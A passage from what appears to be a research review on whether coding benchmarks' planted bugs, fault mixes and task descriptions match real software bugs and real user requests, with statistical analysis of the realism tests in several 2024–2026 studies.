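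To justify using mutants to grade models, researchers would have to compare how models perform on mutants and on real bugs. Mahmud did this with hardware code and found that models missed real bugs about three times as often as mutants. How similar the results must be depends on what the benchmark is for. If it is meant to rank models, mutants can be easier than real bugs as long as the models rank in the same order on both. If it is meant to estimate how many bugs a model will miss at work, mutants need to be about as hard as real bugs.

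Benchmark builders can also use mutants to check the tests that score answers, and this use fits the evidence on coupling better. They can mutate an item's reference solution and run the item's tests on the mutants. If many mutants that break the requested behaviour still pass, the tests would probably also accept some wrong answers from models.

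## Can judges tell planted bugs from real ones?

Some benchmark builders run source-discrimination tests, in which they mix planted bugs with real ones, hide where each came from and ask people or models to identify the source. If the judges do little better than guessing, the builders usually conclude that the planted bugs are realistic. The tests with human judges have been too small to support that conclusion, and in one of them the "real" bugs were planted too.

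### What the scores mean

A judge may see one bug at a time and label it real or planted, or see a pair and pick the real one. If there are equal numbers of each, guessing is right 50% of the time. The off-by-one error in `moving_average` looks the same whether someone planted it or made it by accident, so even a perfect judge could only guess at its source. Judges can beat 50% only if some bugs of one kind have features that are rare in the other.

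An accuracy of 55%, though close to guessing, can mean that a judge recognised one bug in ten with certainty and guessed the rest, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. In general, a judge who recognises a share *s* of the bugs and guesses the rest has an accuracy of (1 + *s*)/2, so an accuracy of 60% corresponds to one recognisable bug in five. These shares are minimums, since a more attentive or better-informed judge might recognise more.

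### Two studies with programmers

Pham and colleagues tested the bugs in SWE-Synth, which arose when a model rewrote functions and classes and got them wrong. They recruited 11 people with experience in Python and drew on 200 of these bugs and 200 real ones from GitHub issues. The participants gave 377 answers, or about 34 each, and 55.2% were correct:

| | Answered "real" | Answered "planted" | Share of "planted" answers |
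|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs | 125 | 68 | 35.2% |
| Planted bugs | 101 | 83 | 45.1% |

The participants leaned towards "real", which made up 60% of their answers. As a result, they labelled 64.8% of the real bugs correctly but only 45.1% of the planted ones. The second figure makes the planted bugs look more convincing than they were. Participants answered "planted" about ten percentage points more often for planted bugs than for real ones. The two rates would have been about equal if they couldn't tell the bugs apart, so they probably had some ability to do so.

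The participants saw more than the faulty code, so it is hard to know what they noticed. Each bug came with a fix, an error log and a short description by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Having one model describe all the bugs may have hidden differences between them. The fixes may have made the bugs easier to tell apart, because SWE-Synth's reference fixes are a model's successful repairs. If the participants saw those, some may have recognised the style of the fix rather than anything about the bug.

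The second study is in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which introduces PDB, a benchmark that tests whether models fix bugs with small, targeted changes or rewrite the whole program. Language models planted the bugs in correct solutions to existing programming tasks. To test realism, the researchers mixed 100 PDB items based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, with 100 items from DebugBench, an older benchmark. The PDB items were split evenly among those with one, two, three and four bugs, and the DebugBench items had similar numbers of bugs and similar kinds of problem.

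Experts with more than five years of Python experience then read each task description and faulty program and decided whether the bug had occurred naturally or a language model had injected it. They were right 55.0% of the time, which does not differ significantly from 50% (p = 0.179). *Precise Debugging Benchmark* finds no evidence that experts can reliably tell its bugs from naturally occurring ones.

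### Why a non-significant result isn't enough

Experts who were purely guessing would score at least this far from 50% in about 18% of such studies (p = 0.179), so guessing is a reasonable explanation of the result. But a true accuracy of 60% fits about equally well, because the observed 55% is as far from 60% as from 50%. At that accuracy, the experts would be recognising at least one bug in five.

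Statistical significance also depends on the number of answers. Pham and colleagues' participants had almost the same accuracy as the PDB experts but gave 377 answers instead of 200. If those answers were independent, the p-value would be about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. A smaller study is therefore more likely to give a non-significant result, which a builder could mistake for proof of realism.

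An equivalence test avoids this problem by requiring evidence that any difference is small. The researcher first chooses a margin, which is a range of accuracies close enough to 50% to count as guessing. The usual method then runs two tests, one to rule out accuracies above the range and one to rule out accuracies below it, each with a 5% risk of error. In practice, this means that the whole 90% confidence interval has to fall inside the margin. For *n* independent judgements with an observed accuracy of *a*, the interval is approximately

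*a* ± 1.645 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

The intervals are 49.2% to 60.8% for PDB and 51.0% to 59.4% for SWE-Synth. Neither fits inside the 45% to 55% margin used in *WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu et al., 2026), and the SWE-Synth interval excludes 50%.

The same formula shows how large a study has to be. Suppose that judges score exactly 50%. The interval then extends 1.645 × √(0.25/*n*) on either side, and this must be no more than 0.05 to stay within Qi and colleagues' margin. Solving for *n* gives

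*n* ≥ 0.25 × (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 271

So 200 judgements could not have shown equivalence by this standard, whatever the experts answered. Even 271 would be enough only if the judges scored exactly 50%, and judges who are guessing will usually score a little above or below that. To have an 80% chance of passing when the judges are guessing, a study needs about 860 independent judgements.

More answers at the same accuracy wouldn't have helped either study, because an interval centred on 55% always extends past the edge of the margin. Real studies need more judgements than calculated here, because answers from the same person or about the same bug are not independent.

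### The WitnessGym test

Among these benchmarks, only WitnessGym's builders ran a formal equivalence test. WitnessGym gives a coding agent a reported bug and its location in a Java project, and the agent has to write a test that exposes the bug. For each case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given one of ten bug types, such as an inverted condition, and planted a bug of that type. It then restructured the surrounding code in one to ten steps without removing the bug.

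To test realism, Qi and colleagues sampled 700 planted bugs and paired each with a historical bug from the same project that involved a similar amount of changed code. They presented every bug as a patch that turns working code into faulty code, reversing the original fixes to create the historical patches. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged which patch in each pair was more realistic, and choosing the historical one counted as correct. Each model judged every pair twice, with the positions swapped the second time.

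| Planted bugs | Judges | Judgements | Accuracy | 90% interval | Within 45–55%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Synth | 11 programmers | 377 | 55.2% | 51.0–59.4% | No |
| PDB | Python experts | 200 | 55.0% | 49.2–60.8% | No |
| WitnessGym | GPT-5.6-Terra | 1,400 | 51.6% | 49.1–54.2% | Yes |
| WitnessGym | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,400 | 52.1% | 49.6–54.6% | Yes |

Qi and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole groups of related judgements, so they did not treat two answers about the same pair as independent. The intervals are as wide as those from about 1,000 independent judgements.

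Each judge also labelled single patches as planted or historical, three times per patch. Their accuracies were 51.7% and 52.1%, with intervals of 50.1–53.4% and 50.5–53.7%. Both intervals lie inside the margin, but neither includes 50%. The judges could probably tell the two kinds apart slightly better than chance, but the difference was small enough to count as equivalence under this margin. A large study can find both a statistically significant difference and equivalence, because the two are tested separately.

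One of the additional measures, which uses the probabilities the judges gave and not just their choices, fell just outside the margin. Its interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6 extended to 55.3%.

### Could the judges have noticed a difference?

A judge who isn't paying attention also scores 50%, so a low score means little unless the judge can recognise an obviously artificial bug. Qi and colleagues checked this with positive controls. In 100 of the pairs, they added obvious signs of artificial editing to the planted patches, such as unnecessary helper functions, redundant wrappers and unnatural comments. GPT-5.6-Terra then chose the historical patch 92.0% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 84.5% of the time. Neither human study describes a control like this.

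The controls rule out careless judging, but a judge who notices a pointless wrapper might still miss a subtler difference, such as a bug in a place where developers seldom make mistakes. Controls with progressively weaker signs of planting would show how small a difference the judges can detect.

The judges' answers weren't random, either. GPT-5.6-Terra chose the same patch when the order was swapped for 479 of the 700 pairs, compared with about 350 expected from random guessing. In those 479 pairs, it chose the historical patch 251 times and the planted one 228 times. It seems to have applied fairly stable criteria for what a realistic bug looks like, but they had little to do with whether a bug was historical or planted. Asking the same judges more questions would not correct such criteria. A program trained on labelled examples of both kinds might find differences that both judges missed.

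The choice of patches may also have made the test harder. More than half of WitnessGym's 1,300 cases contain an inverted or weakened condition. In a subset of 400 of these cases, the final patch averaged 65 lines after one restructuring step and 244 lines after ten. Even allowing for unchanged context lines, these patches are much longer than the typical SWE-bench fix. Historical bugs of similar size must be unusually large too, and large fixes often contain unrelated changes. The judges may have been comparing two messy patches in which the bug was hard to find.

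So the result applies to these two judges and to large patches in six Java projects. Qi and colleagues note that it does not show that planted and historical bugs are equivalent overall, and they suggest asking developers to judge the bugs as well.

### Real bugs that were also planted

A test of whether judges can tell planted bugs from real ones also depends on which bugs serve as the real ones. Pham and colleagues took theirs from GitHub issues, and Qi and colleagues used recorded historical bugs. But the PDB study took its supposedly natural bugs from DebugBench, and a language model had planted those too.

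Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *DebugBench*, collected correct solutions from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and asked GPT-4 to add a bug of a given type to each. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* calls DebugBench synthetic in one place but treats its bugs as naturally occurring in another. A model had in fact injected the bugs in all 200 programs, so an expert who recognised this every time would have scored 50%, the same as someone who guessed.

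The test in effect measured whether the experts could tell newer models' work from GPT-4's. Their 55% result is therefore almost no evidence of how PDB's bugs compare with human mistakes, and a larger sample would not change that.

DebugBench also represents real bugs poorly because of the giveaway comments and syntax errors that Szalontai and colleagues reported. Tian and colleagues did have three programmers check the quality of 180 cases. The programmers judged that 93.2% resembled bugs people meet when debugging and had no obvious clues. One case they rejected was a program whose undefined object was named `undefined`.

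To defend the realism of the bugs more directly, Tian and colleagues compared them with QuixBugs, a set of 40 short programs in Python and Java. The programs come from the Quixey Challenge, a contest that gave programmers a minute to fix a one-line fault in a short algorithm. Tian and colleagues describe these faults as "based on real-world scenarios", but the organisers probably planted them, even if they had real mistakes in mind, because each puzzle needed a small, known fault.

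The judges were GPT-4, which had planted the DebugBench bugs, and Claude 3 Sonnet. Each made 420 comparisons between bugs of the same type, choosing the one it considered more likely to occur in practice. GPT-4 chose the DebugBench bug 57.1% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 53.1%. GPT-4 may have favoured its own bugs, but the four-point gap is weak evidence of that.

The comparison also left out some of the QuixBugs faults. Three QuixBugs fault types, including a missing line and a missing function call, have no counterpart in DebugBench. These are errors of omission, and many real fixes add something that was missing.

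PDB's claim to realism rests on a comparison with DebugBench, whose own claim rests on a comparison with contest puzzles. Neither comparison includes a bug known to be accidental. Real mistakes are easy to find, because people submit huge numbers of wrong answers to programming contests. Szalontai and colleagues and Granger and colleagues have both built collections from such submissions, so researchers could compare PDB's bugs with real ones in the same kind of program.

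### When judges prefer the planted bug

Chen and colleagues used a different question to test SWE-at-Scale, their bug generator trained on reversed fixes. Three engineers with at least three years of experience saw the issue description and patch for a planted bug and for a real one in the same context, and chose the bug they would be more likely to meet in real development. The majority decided each comparison.

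The engineers chose the planted bug in 55.9% of comparisons for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+, the version that first describes the bug in words. The best version of LLM-Rewrite, in which a model reimplements a function, reached 51.8%. LLM-Modify, which asks a model to break the code, did much worse.

Majority voting exaggerates a shared preference. If each engineer independently favoured the planted bug 57.5% of the time, the majority would favour it in about 61.2% of comparisons. The uncertainty depends on the number of pairs compared. If there were 100 pairs, the 90% interval around 61.2% would run from about 53% to 69%, and the interval around 55.9% would include 50%.

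If the planted bugs were representative of real bugs, the engineers would have preferred them about half the time. A clear preference in either direction is evidence that the two sets differ. The 61.2% figure can't literally mean that the planted bugs are more realistic than the real ones, since the real bugs did occur.

When judges compare a planted bug with a real one, their preference depends on how plausible each looks, and real bugs can look implausible. Suppose 60% of real bugs are ordinary mistakes and 40% are odd ones, caused by a strange setting or a forgotten assumption, while a generator produces only ordinary mistakes. If judges always prefer an ordinary bug to an odd one and guess when both are ordinary, they will choose the planted bug in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of pairs. A benchmark made this way would look very realistic in pairwise comparisons but badly misrepresent how often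 each kind of bug occurs.

In WitnessGym, Qi and colleagues also asked for the more realistic patch and counted the historical one as correct. Scored the same way, the engineers in Chen and colleagues' study were 38.8% accurate for SWE-at-Scale+ and 44.1% for SWE-at-Scale, both below the 45% to 55% margin. The best version of LLM-Rewrite, at 48.2%, comes closest to being indistinguishable from real bugs, although the engineers chose it less often.

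The issue descriptions may also have affected the choice. A model wrote the issues for the planted bugs, using good issues as examples, while the real issues came from users and can be long or confusing. An engineer might prefer the clearer description without finding the bug itself more likely. Showing engineers only the code would separate the two effects.

These results are better suited to comparing ways of planting bugs, since the real bugs then only have to serve as a common reference point.

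### Realism ratings and difficulty

Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used ratings instead of comparisons in *BuggyMLE*. In their benchmark, one agent plants bugs in programs that train machine-learning models, and another has to repair them. A language model rated the realism of the bugs from 1 to 5 and gave nearly half of them a 4 or 5. An expert in the field looked at 30 randomly chosen bugs and considered 27 plausible in professional code.

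These numbers are hard to interpret without ratings of real bugs, because the same model might give a 4 or 5 to 90% of real machine-learning bugs or to only 30%. The expert's sample had only 30 bugs, so the true share of plausible ones could easily be closer to 80% than to 90%.

The ratings did correlate with difficulty. Every model Wu and colleagues evaluated fixed bugs rated 4 or 5 least often. These bugs were typically poor but defensible choices, such as discarding too many of the examples that lack what the program is learning to detect. Such a choice worsens results on a particular dataset but contains no error a reader could point to.

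Wu and colleagues conclude that greater realism makes bugs harder to repair. A simpler explanation is that the realism rating partly measures how well a bug is hidden. Deliberate sabotage is easy to spot, so it gets a low rating and models fix it easily. The agent that planted the bugs also often added comments justifying its changes, which could raise a bug's rating and mislead the model repairing it. Some of these bugs may also be hard because the model can't determine which of several reasonable settings the original program used.

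Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. The engineers rated LLM-Modify's bugs least plausible, and these were the easiest planted bugs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to fix. They rated SWE-at-Scale+'s bugs most plausible, and these were the hardest. But the model found the real SWE-bench Verified tasks easier than any of the planted bugs, so choosing the most plausible planted bugs would have made the benchmark's difficulty less realistic. The engineers found LLM-Rewrite's bugs about as plausible as real ones, with a preference close to 50%, yet the model solved far fewer of them. Contamination may explain part of that gap.

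Bugs that look alike can differ in difficulty because a judge and a model usually face different tasks. A judge who sees a patch already knows which lines changed, while a model may have to find those lines among thousands of files or work out which inputs make them fail. Mahmud's hardware mutants, for instance, could pass for an engineer's mistakes, but models still missed them less often than real bugs.

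Qi and colleagues kept the type of bug fixed and varied the code around it. They gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-5.4, 400 cases with an inverted or weakened condition, along with a list of the functions that ran on the way to the bug. The agent wrote a working test for 80% of the cases whose code had gone through one restructuring step, but for 59% of those that had gone through ten. It also succeeded in 80% of cases where the route to the bug involved at most 40 functions, but in 52% where it involved more than 120.

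## Do the faults in benchmarks match those found in practice?

A planted bug can be plausible and still belong to a type that programmers rarely produce. Researchers can check a whole benchmark by sorting its faults and a sample of faults from real software into the same categories, then comparing the share in each category. They can do the same with the mistakes that coding models make in use. Both comparisons depend on who chose the categories and which real failures were recorded.

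### Sorting bugs by type

Many researchers use Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), a scheme that Chillarege and colleagues published in 1992. It has eight types, and each bug should fit exactly one:

- Checking: a wrong or missing condition, such as Django's rule that accepted a trailing line break.
- Assignment: a wrong value.
- Algorithm: a wrong way of computing a result.
- Interface: an error in how parts of a program work together.
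- Timing/serialization: an error in the order of operations or in how a program stores and sends data.
- Build/package/merge: an error in how a program fits with its libraries and versions.
- Function: a fault in a major capability, serious enough to require a design change.
- Documentation: an error in the manuals.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* used ODC to guide the models that planted PDB's bugs. The pipeline chose each bug's type at random, because models otherwise tended to repeat one type, usually checking errors. PDB omits function and documentation errors, which can't be created by editing a few lines of code, and counts errors in using outside libraries as build/package/merge errors. It divides the remaining five types into 23 sub-categories.

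The default rules of two mutation tools, PIT for Java and mutmut for Python, reach only 10 of these 23. They produce off-by-one errors, reversed conditions and wrong arithmetic. They miss 13 others, including calls to library functions that the data doesn't support, conflicts between library versions, missing checks, and slow operations that block other tasks. They also miss most faults involving shared mutable state, in which two parts of a program change the same data by accident. Here is an invented example:

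```python
def add_sale(sale, sales=[]):
    sales.append(sale)
    return sales
```

Python creates the default list once, when it defines the function, so every call that doesn't supply its own list adds to the same one. Tuesday's report would therefore begin with Monday's sales. A correct version would use `None` as the default and create a new list inside the function. A rule that plants the bug in the correct version would have to change the default and remove the code that creates the list.

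The figure of 10 out of 23 is a count of labels, not a share of real bugs. Some of the labels in PDB's list also overlap. Variable shadowing, in which an inner variable hides an outer one of the same name, appears under both assignment and checking. Reusing the name of a built-in function appears under both types with different labels, and both labels are among the 13 that the rules do not cover. Other sets of rules cover more kinds of fault. For example, SWE-smith's rules can delete whole blocks of code, which could produce a missing check.

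In an early pilot for PDB, frontier models passed the tests on at least 90% of bugs made in the style of mutation rules, and their edits were at least 90% precise, meaning that nearly all the lines they changed needed changing. On PDB's full set of 7,589 items with model-planted bugs, nine models passed the tests on 67–85% of items, with a precision of 50–78%. These results fit the evidence that rule-made bugs are easy, but they don't show that the missing categories are harder, because many of the PDB items contain several bugs and the description of the pilot doesn't name the models.

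Build/package/merge faults, which the rules miss entirely, seem to be fairly easy to find. Of the five models with results for each type of bug, four found a larger share of these faults than of any other type. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* suggests that models see many such faults in training. Adding the missing types to a benchmark could therefore raise scores.

### How the mix of faults changes a score

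Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, and a researcher has classified both its faults and a representative sample of real ones. All the numbers here are invented:

| Type of fault | Share of benchmark | Share in the field | Model's repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 60% | 25% | 95% |
| Assignment | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Algorithm | 15% | 40% | 60% |
| Build/package/merge | 5% | 15% | 80% |

For the benchmark to match the shares found in practice, 35% of its items would have to change type. This figure is half the sum of the differences between the two columns of shares, (35 + 0 + 25 + 10)/2 = 35 points.

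If *w* is the share of each type and *r* is the model's repair rate for that type, then

score = Σ *w* × *r*

With the benchmark's shares, the model scores 0.57 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 88%. With the field shares, it scores 0.24 + 0.18 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 78%. The score drops because checking errors, which the model repairs well, make up a smaller share of the faults in the field.

Reweighting can't make up for a fault type the benchmark lacks. If the benchmark had no build/package/merge items, the researcher would know only that the field score lies between 66% and 81%, depending on how the model handles those faults. Small categories also make the reweighted score less stable. The benchmark actually has ten build/package/merge items, and each counts for half a point in the original score but 1.5 points after reweighting.

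The method also assumes that a planted fault is as hard as a real fault of the same type. This is risky because real bugs were harder than mutants in Mahmud's hardware comparison. PDB's coverage analysis also doesn't show how often programmers produce each type of fault, only which types a method can produce.

### The bugs in code that models write

The right mix of faults also depends on whether people or models wrote the code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected functions by human programmers from more than 34,000 GitHub projects. They gave the functions' docstrings to three AI assistants, which wrote their own versions, producing 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C. They then used static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code, to flag possible defects, and sorted most of these into ODC types.

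In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), an earlier version of the study, interface problems made up more than 250,000 of the 429,247 findings in human-written Python. Model-written code had simpler, more repetitive problems, such as function inputs that the code never uses. A benchmark built from human bugs might therefore be a poor test of a tool that reviews model-written code.

However, a static analyser's warning doesn't show that the code would fail a test. An unused input may do no harm, and the model may have ignored it because the docstring didn't explain its purpose. The model-written functions were also only about half as long as the human ones. Newer models have similar problems. Improta and colleagues later gave Claude Opus 4.8 600 especially error-prone tasks, and the analysers found defects in about two-thirds of its answers.

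In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) sorted 333 faulty Python functions into ten patterns. The functions had failed tests and were written by three early models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. The most common pattern, at about a fifth, was misinterpreting the request. Others included referring to objects that don't exist and copying an example in the prompt too closely.

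One task was to list a program's command-line flags in a single string. Codex's function failed because it also sorted the flags, which the request hadn't mentioned. Tambon and colleagues call this a "non-prompted consideration" and think a human developer would rarely do it. PDB's scheme could classify it only as some kind of algorithm error, which wouldn't show that Codex had added an unrequested step.

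Tambon and colleagues left out functions that rely on other code in the same project, because the docstring alone might not give a model enough information. This is fair to the models, but it biases the sample by excluding mistakes that come from misunderstanding a large project. The models are also several generations old, so the shares are weak evidence about current models.

Granger and colleagues considered collecting errors that models had made by accident for *Tricky²*, but judged this infeasible on a large scale, partly because records rarely show which code a model wrote. Instead, they had models plant bugs of five types. The types came from a survey of mistakes by novice programmers, who may not make the same kinds of mistakes as models.

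### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Pull requests from coding agents are an exception, because they often show which agent wrote the code. The AIDev dataset contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub between January and July 2025.

Four research teams have read samples of rejected pull requests to find out what went wrong. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared 545 from agents with 109 from people. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 that had received human comments. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) considered only bug fixes.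 Projects had rejected 46% of these, and the study examined 306 of the rejected ones.

| Study | Rejected agent pull requests | Clear technical failure | No clear reason or no human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | 33% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 22% | 38% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 13% | 49% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 1% | 69% |

The share of clear technical failures ranges from 1% to 36%, although all four samples come from the same dataset. Much of this gap probably comes from how each team treated failed automated checks. Ehsani and colleagues blamed failed checks for 99 rejections, and without those rejections their share of technical failures would fall from 22% to 6%. Nakashima and colleagues had no such category and looked for reasons in the discussion, so they would have recorded no reason for a pull request that failed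 its tests and was closed without comment. Peralta and colleagues counted failed checks as evidence and excluded pull requests without human comments, so their share is higher.

Many rejections had little to do with the quality of the code. In Ehsani and colleagues' sample, 142 pull requests duplicated other work. Devin automatically closes pull requests after a week without activity, and inactivity explained 32% of its rejections in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. A benchmark like SWE-bench can't reproduce such outcomes, because nobody else is working on the project and every patch either passes or fails the tests.

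Nakashima and colleagues found seven reasons for rejection that appeared only among the agents' pull requests. One was excessive size, which accounted for 8 of the 545 rejections. If it accounted for the same share of human rejections, a sample of 109 would still contain no examples about 20% of the time. Most of the other reasons were even rarer, so the list is weak evidence that agents fail in ways that people don't. Bugs and broken interfaces accounted for about 1% of rejections in both groups.

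Acceptance is an imperfect record of faults too. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. In 28 of them, the agent had revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer had added changes directly. Counting only rejected pull requests would miss whatever was wrong with these 56. Agents have also improved a lot since mid-2025, so even a perfect classification of this dataset would be out of date.

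### Mistakes that later work builds on

Some failures appear only when an agent continues from its own earlier work. Suppose an agent writes the `moving_average` function and leaves out the last average, but its tests miss the error. The next request is for an alert when the latest average falls below a target. Even if the agent writes the alert code correctly, the alert will be one reading behind. An ordinary benchmark would start the second request from the developers' correct code, so the first mistake could not affect the alert.

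*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduces BOBA-Bench, which measures this problem using 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes from the histories of 140 Python projects. Models wrote a request for each change, based on the tests the developers had added. An agent receives the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, and works on the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check every step, but the agent never learns the results.

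On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests given on their own but only 51% of chains. This drop alone doesn't show that early mistakes make later ones more likely, because an agent that independently failed one request in 20 would finish a chain of 20 requests without any failures only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Agents completed about 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. The 51% figure is higher partly because a chain counts as complete if the final code passes every test, even if the agent made a mistake and later repaired it.

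The results for individual requests are better evidence. Within the chains, agents passed 66–84% of requests, and they did worse as unrepaired failures accumulated:

| Model | Chains completed | Next request passed, no earlier failures remaining | Next request passed, three or more remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 94% | 69% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 93% | 83% |
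| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 91% | 67% |

This pattern could arise partly because failures cluster in difficult projects. To check, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' own code. After an unnoticed mistake, agents failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than they did on the developers' code. When the agents' earlier work had passed its tests, the average difference was only one point. The damage therefore came mainly from the mistakes, not from a general weakness in the agents' code.

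For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failure was breaking something unrelated to the request. Agents also left out parts of a request or wrote code that never ran, and their own tests did little to prevent misses. They later fixed only 14–33% of the test failures. Review by another model would not have helped much, because the models judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time. A simple message that verification had failed, followed by one attempt at repair, raised chain completion from 51% to 59%.

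### Why single requests can't show this

Cuadron and Gupta name three conditions for observing the problem: the agent's work persists, the requests depend on one another, and hidden tests determine whether the work is correct. SWE-bench meets only the third, although they say that single-request benchmarks meet none. Each SWE-bench item starts afresh and ends after one patch, so a mistake can make the model fail only that item, and only if the tests catch it. Adding more items of the same kind would not change this.

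BOBA-Bench is artificial in other respects. Its requests are detailed specifications with a median length of 493 words. In practice, a user who noticed a problem would normally mention it. Most of the projects are small. In a typical chain of 20 requests, the longest run of dependent requests is only six, counting a request as dependent on another if it uses a function, class or module that the other introduced.

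### Who chooses the categories

Ehsani and colleagues' experience shows how much the categories can depend on who chooses them. Two researchers first labelled 50 rejected pull requests, and their agreement was only 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed their differences, revised the categories and labelled another 50, which brought agreement across all 100 to 0.91. High agreement shows that people can apply a set of categories consistently, but another team might agree just as closely using different categories and get different shares.

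Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, merged more than sixty types of agent failure from 27 papers into six groups, and acknowledged that others might have grouped them differently. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) extends Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) to cover problems specific to AI. For BOBA-Bench, a language model assigned the causes of failure from a list of 17, and no person relabelled them. The main results come from hidden tests and don't depend on those labels.

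Bug collections overrepresent faults that people notice, and even perfect categories can't correct for this. Suppose off-by-one errors and outdated stored data are equally common in a program, but developers notice 80% of the off-by-one errors and 20% of the cases of outdated data. Their records will then contain four off-by-one errors for every case of outdated data. If a model repairs 95% of off-by-one errors and 55% of outdated data cases, its score is 87% when weighted by the records but 75% when weighted by the true mix.

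Rejected pull requests have a similar problem, because developers may discard an agent's worst attempts before anyone opens a pull request. BOBA-Bench's hidden tests reveal mistakes that an agent overlooked and no user has reported, but they can only detect mistakes that the projects' developers thought to test for.

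## Do benchmark requests resemble what users ask for?

A benchmark item can describe a real bug from a real project in a way that few users would. SWE-bench's requests are reports that people wrote for a project's maintainers, often with instructions for reproducing the problem. A developer is more likely to give a coding agent a casual instruction, perhaps with an error message pasted in. The tasks can differ too, since a benchmark usually sets one self-contained task and doesn't let the model ask questions.

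### What people leave out

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The developers' requests came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions recorded with their consent. GPT-5.4 sorted the contents of each text into categories based on GitHub's templates for issues. The table shows how often each category appeared in requests to fix a bug, with invented examples for the `moving_average` fault:

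| Information | Example | Developers' requests | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | "The trend line stops too early." | 99.8% | 100% |
| Desired behaviour | "It should include the latest week." | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce | "Open the dashboard and choose a two-week average." | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment | "I'm on Python 3.12." | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Additional information | "Two customers mentioned it on Monday." | 26.9% | 47.8% |

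Feature requests have a sixth category, motivation, which is the reason for wanting the feature. It appeared in 8.9% of the developers' feature requests and 96.1% of those in the benchmarks. Across bugs and features, 88% of the developers' requests contained only a problem statement or a problem statement with some additional information, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. The developers wrote 87% of their requests in a casual tone, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal.

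A bare request isn't necessarily short or vague. Error messages count as part of the problem statement, and the developers' requests averaged 1,427 characters, not far below the 1,672 to 2,776 of the benchmarks Kim and colleagues measured. One of their bare requests, based on a real Django issue, is "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command," which would give a Django developer a good idea of what to build.

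The 88% figure also depends on which messages count as a user's request. Kim and colleagues started with 1,589 opening messages that asked for new code or debugging, and removed 871 of them, mostly because a model or a tool had produced the text. Of those removed, 523 contained a plan written by Claude Code, which can draft a plan before it edits anything. Leaving these out makes sense in a study of how people write, but the agents that received them probably had much more detailed instructions than a typical user types. The study also covered only the first message, so a user who explained the desired behaviour in a later one would still count as having left it out.

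### The same task with a barer request

To measure the effect on scores, Kim and colleagues took benchmark tasks whose descriptions contained every category of information. GPT-5.4 split each description into these categories and rephrased it as a casual instruction. The researchers then dropped categories until the mix of categories matched the developers' requests. This left 381 tasks, about half bug fixes and half new features. The code, reference solution and tests stayed the same.

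Seven models attempted both versions of each task three times. On average, they resolved 46.8% of tasks with the original descriptions and 40.4% with the barer ones, a fall of 6.4 percentage points. Every model did worse with the barer descriptions, by 4.0 to 8.0 points. The average fall was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for features.

Kim and colleagues also found that the barer requests changed the models' ranking. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. However, it finished only half a point ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus, a gap smaller than the variation in either model's scores between runs. The evidence that barer requests lower scores is much stronger than the evidence that they would change which model a buyer chooses.

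### Which missing information matters

Four of the models also attempted the bug fixes with one category removed at a time. These are their average scores:

| Request | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Original description | 56.2% |
| Same information, casual wording | 56.2% |
| Without additional information | 54.5% |
| Also without environment | 55.1% |
| Also without steps to reproduce | 54.4% |
| Also without desired behaviour (problem statement only) | 46.4% |

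Casual wording made no difference on average. Removing three categories of information lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered them by another 8.0 points, a statistically significant drop for all four models. For new features, leaving out the motivation reduced scores by an average of 3.4 points, but the drop was significant for only one model.

Steps to reproduce and environment details may matter so little because the agent works in a container with the right software versions already installed, and it can run the code to reproduce the bug. A user whose program fails only on one old laptop has information that the agent can't recover this way.

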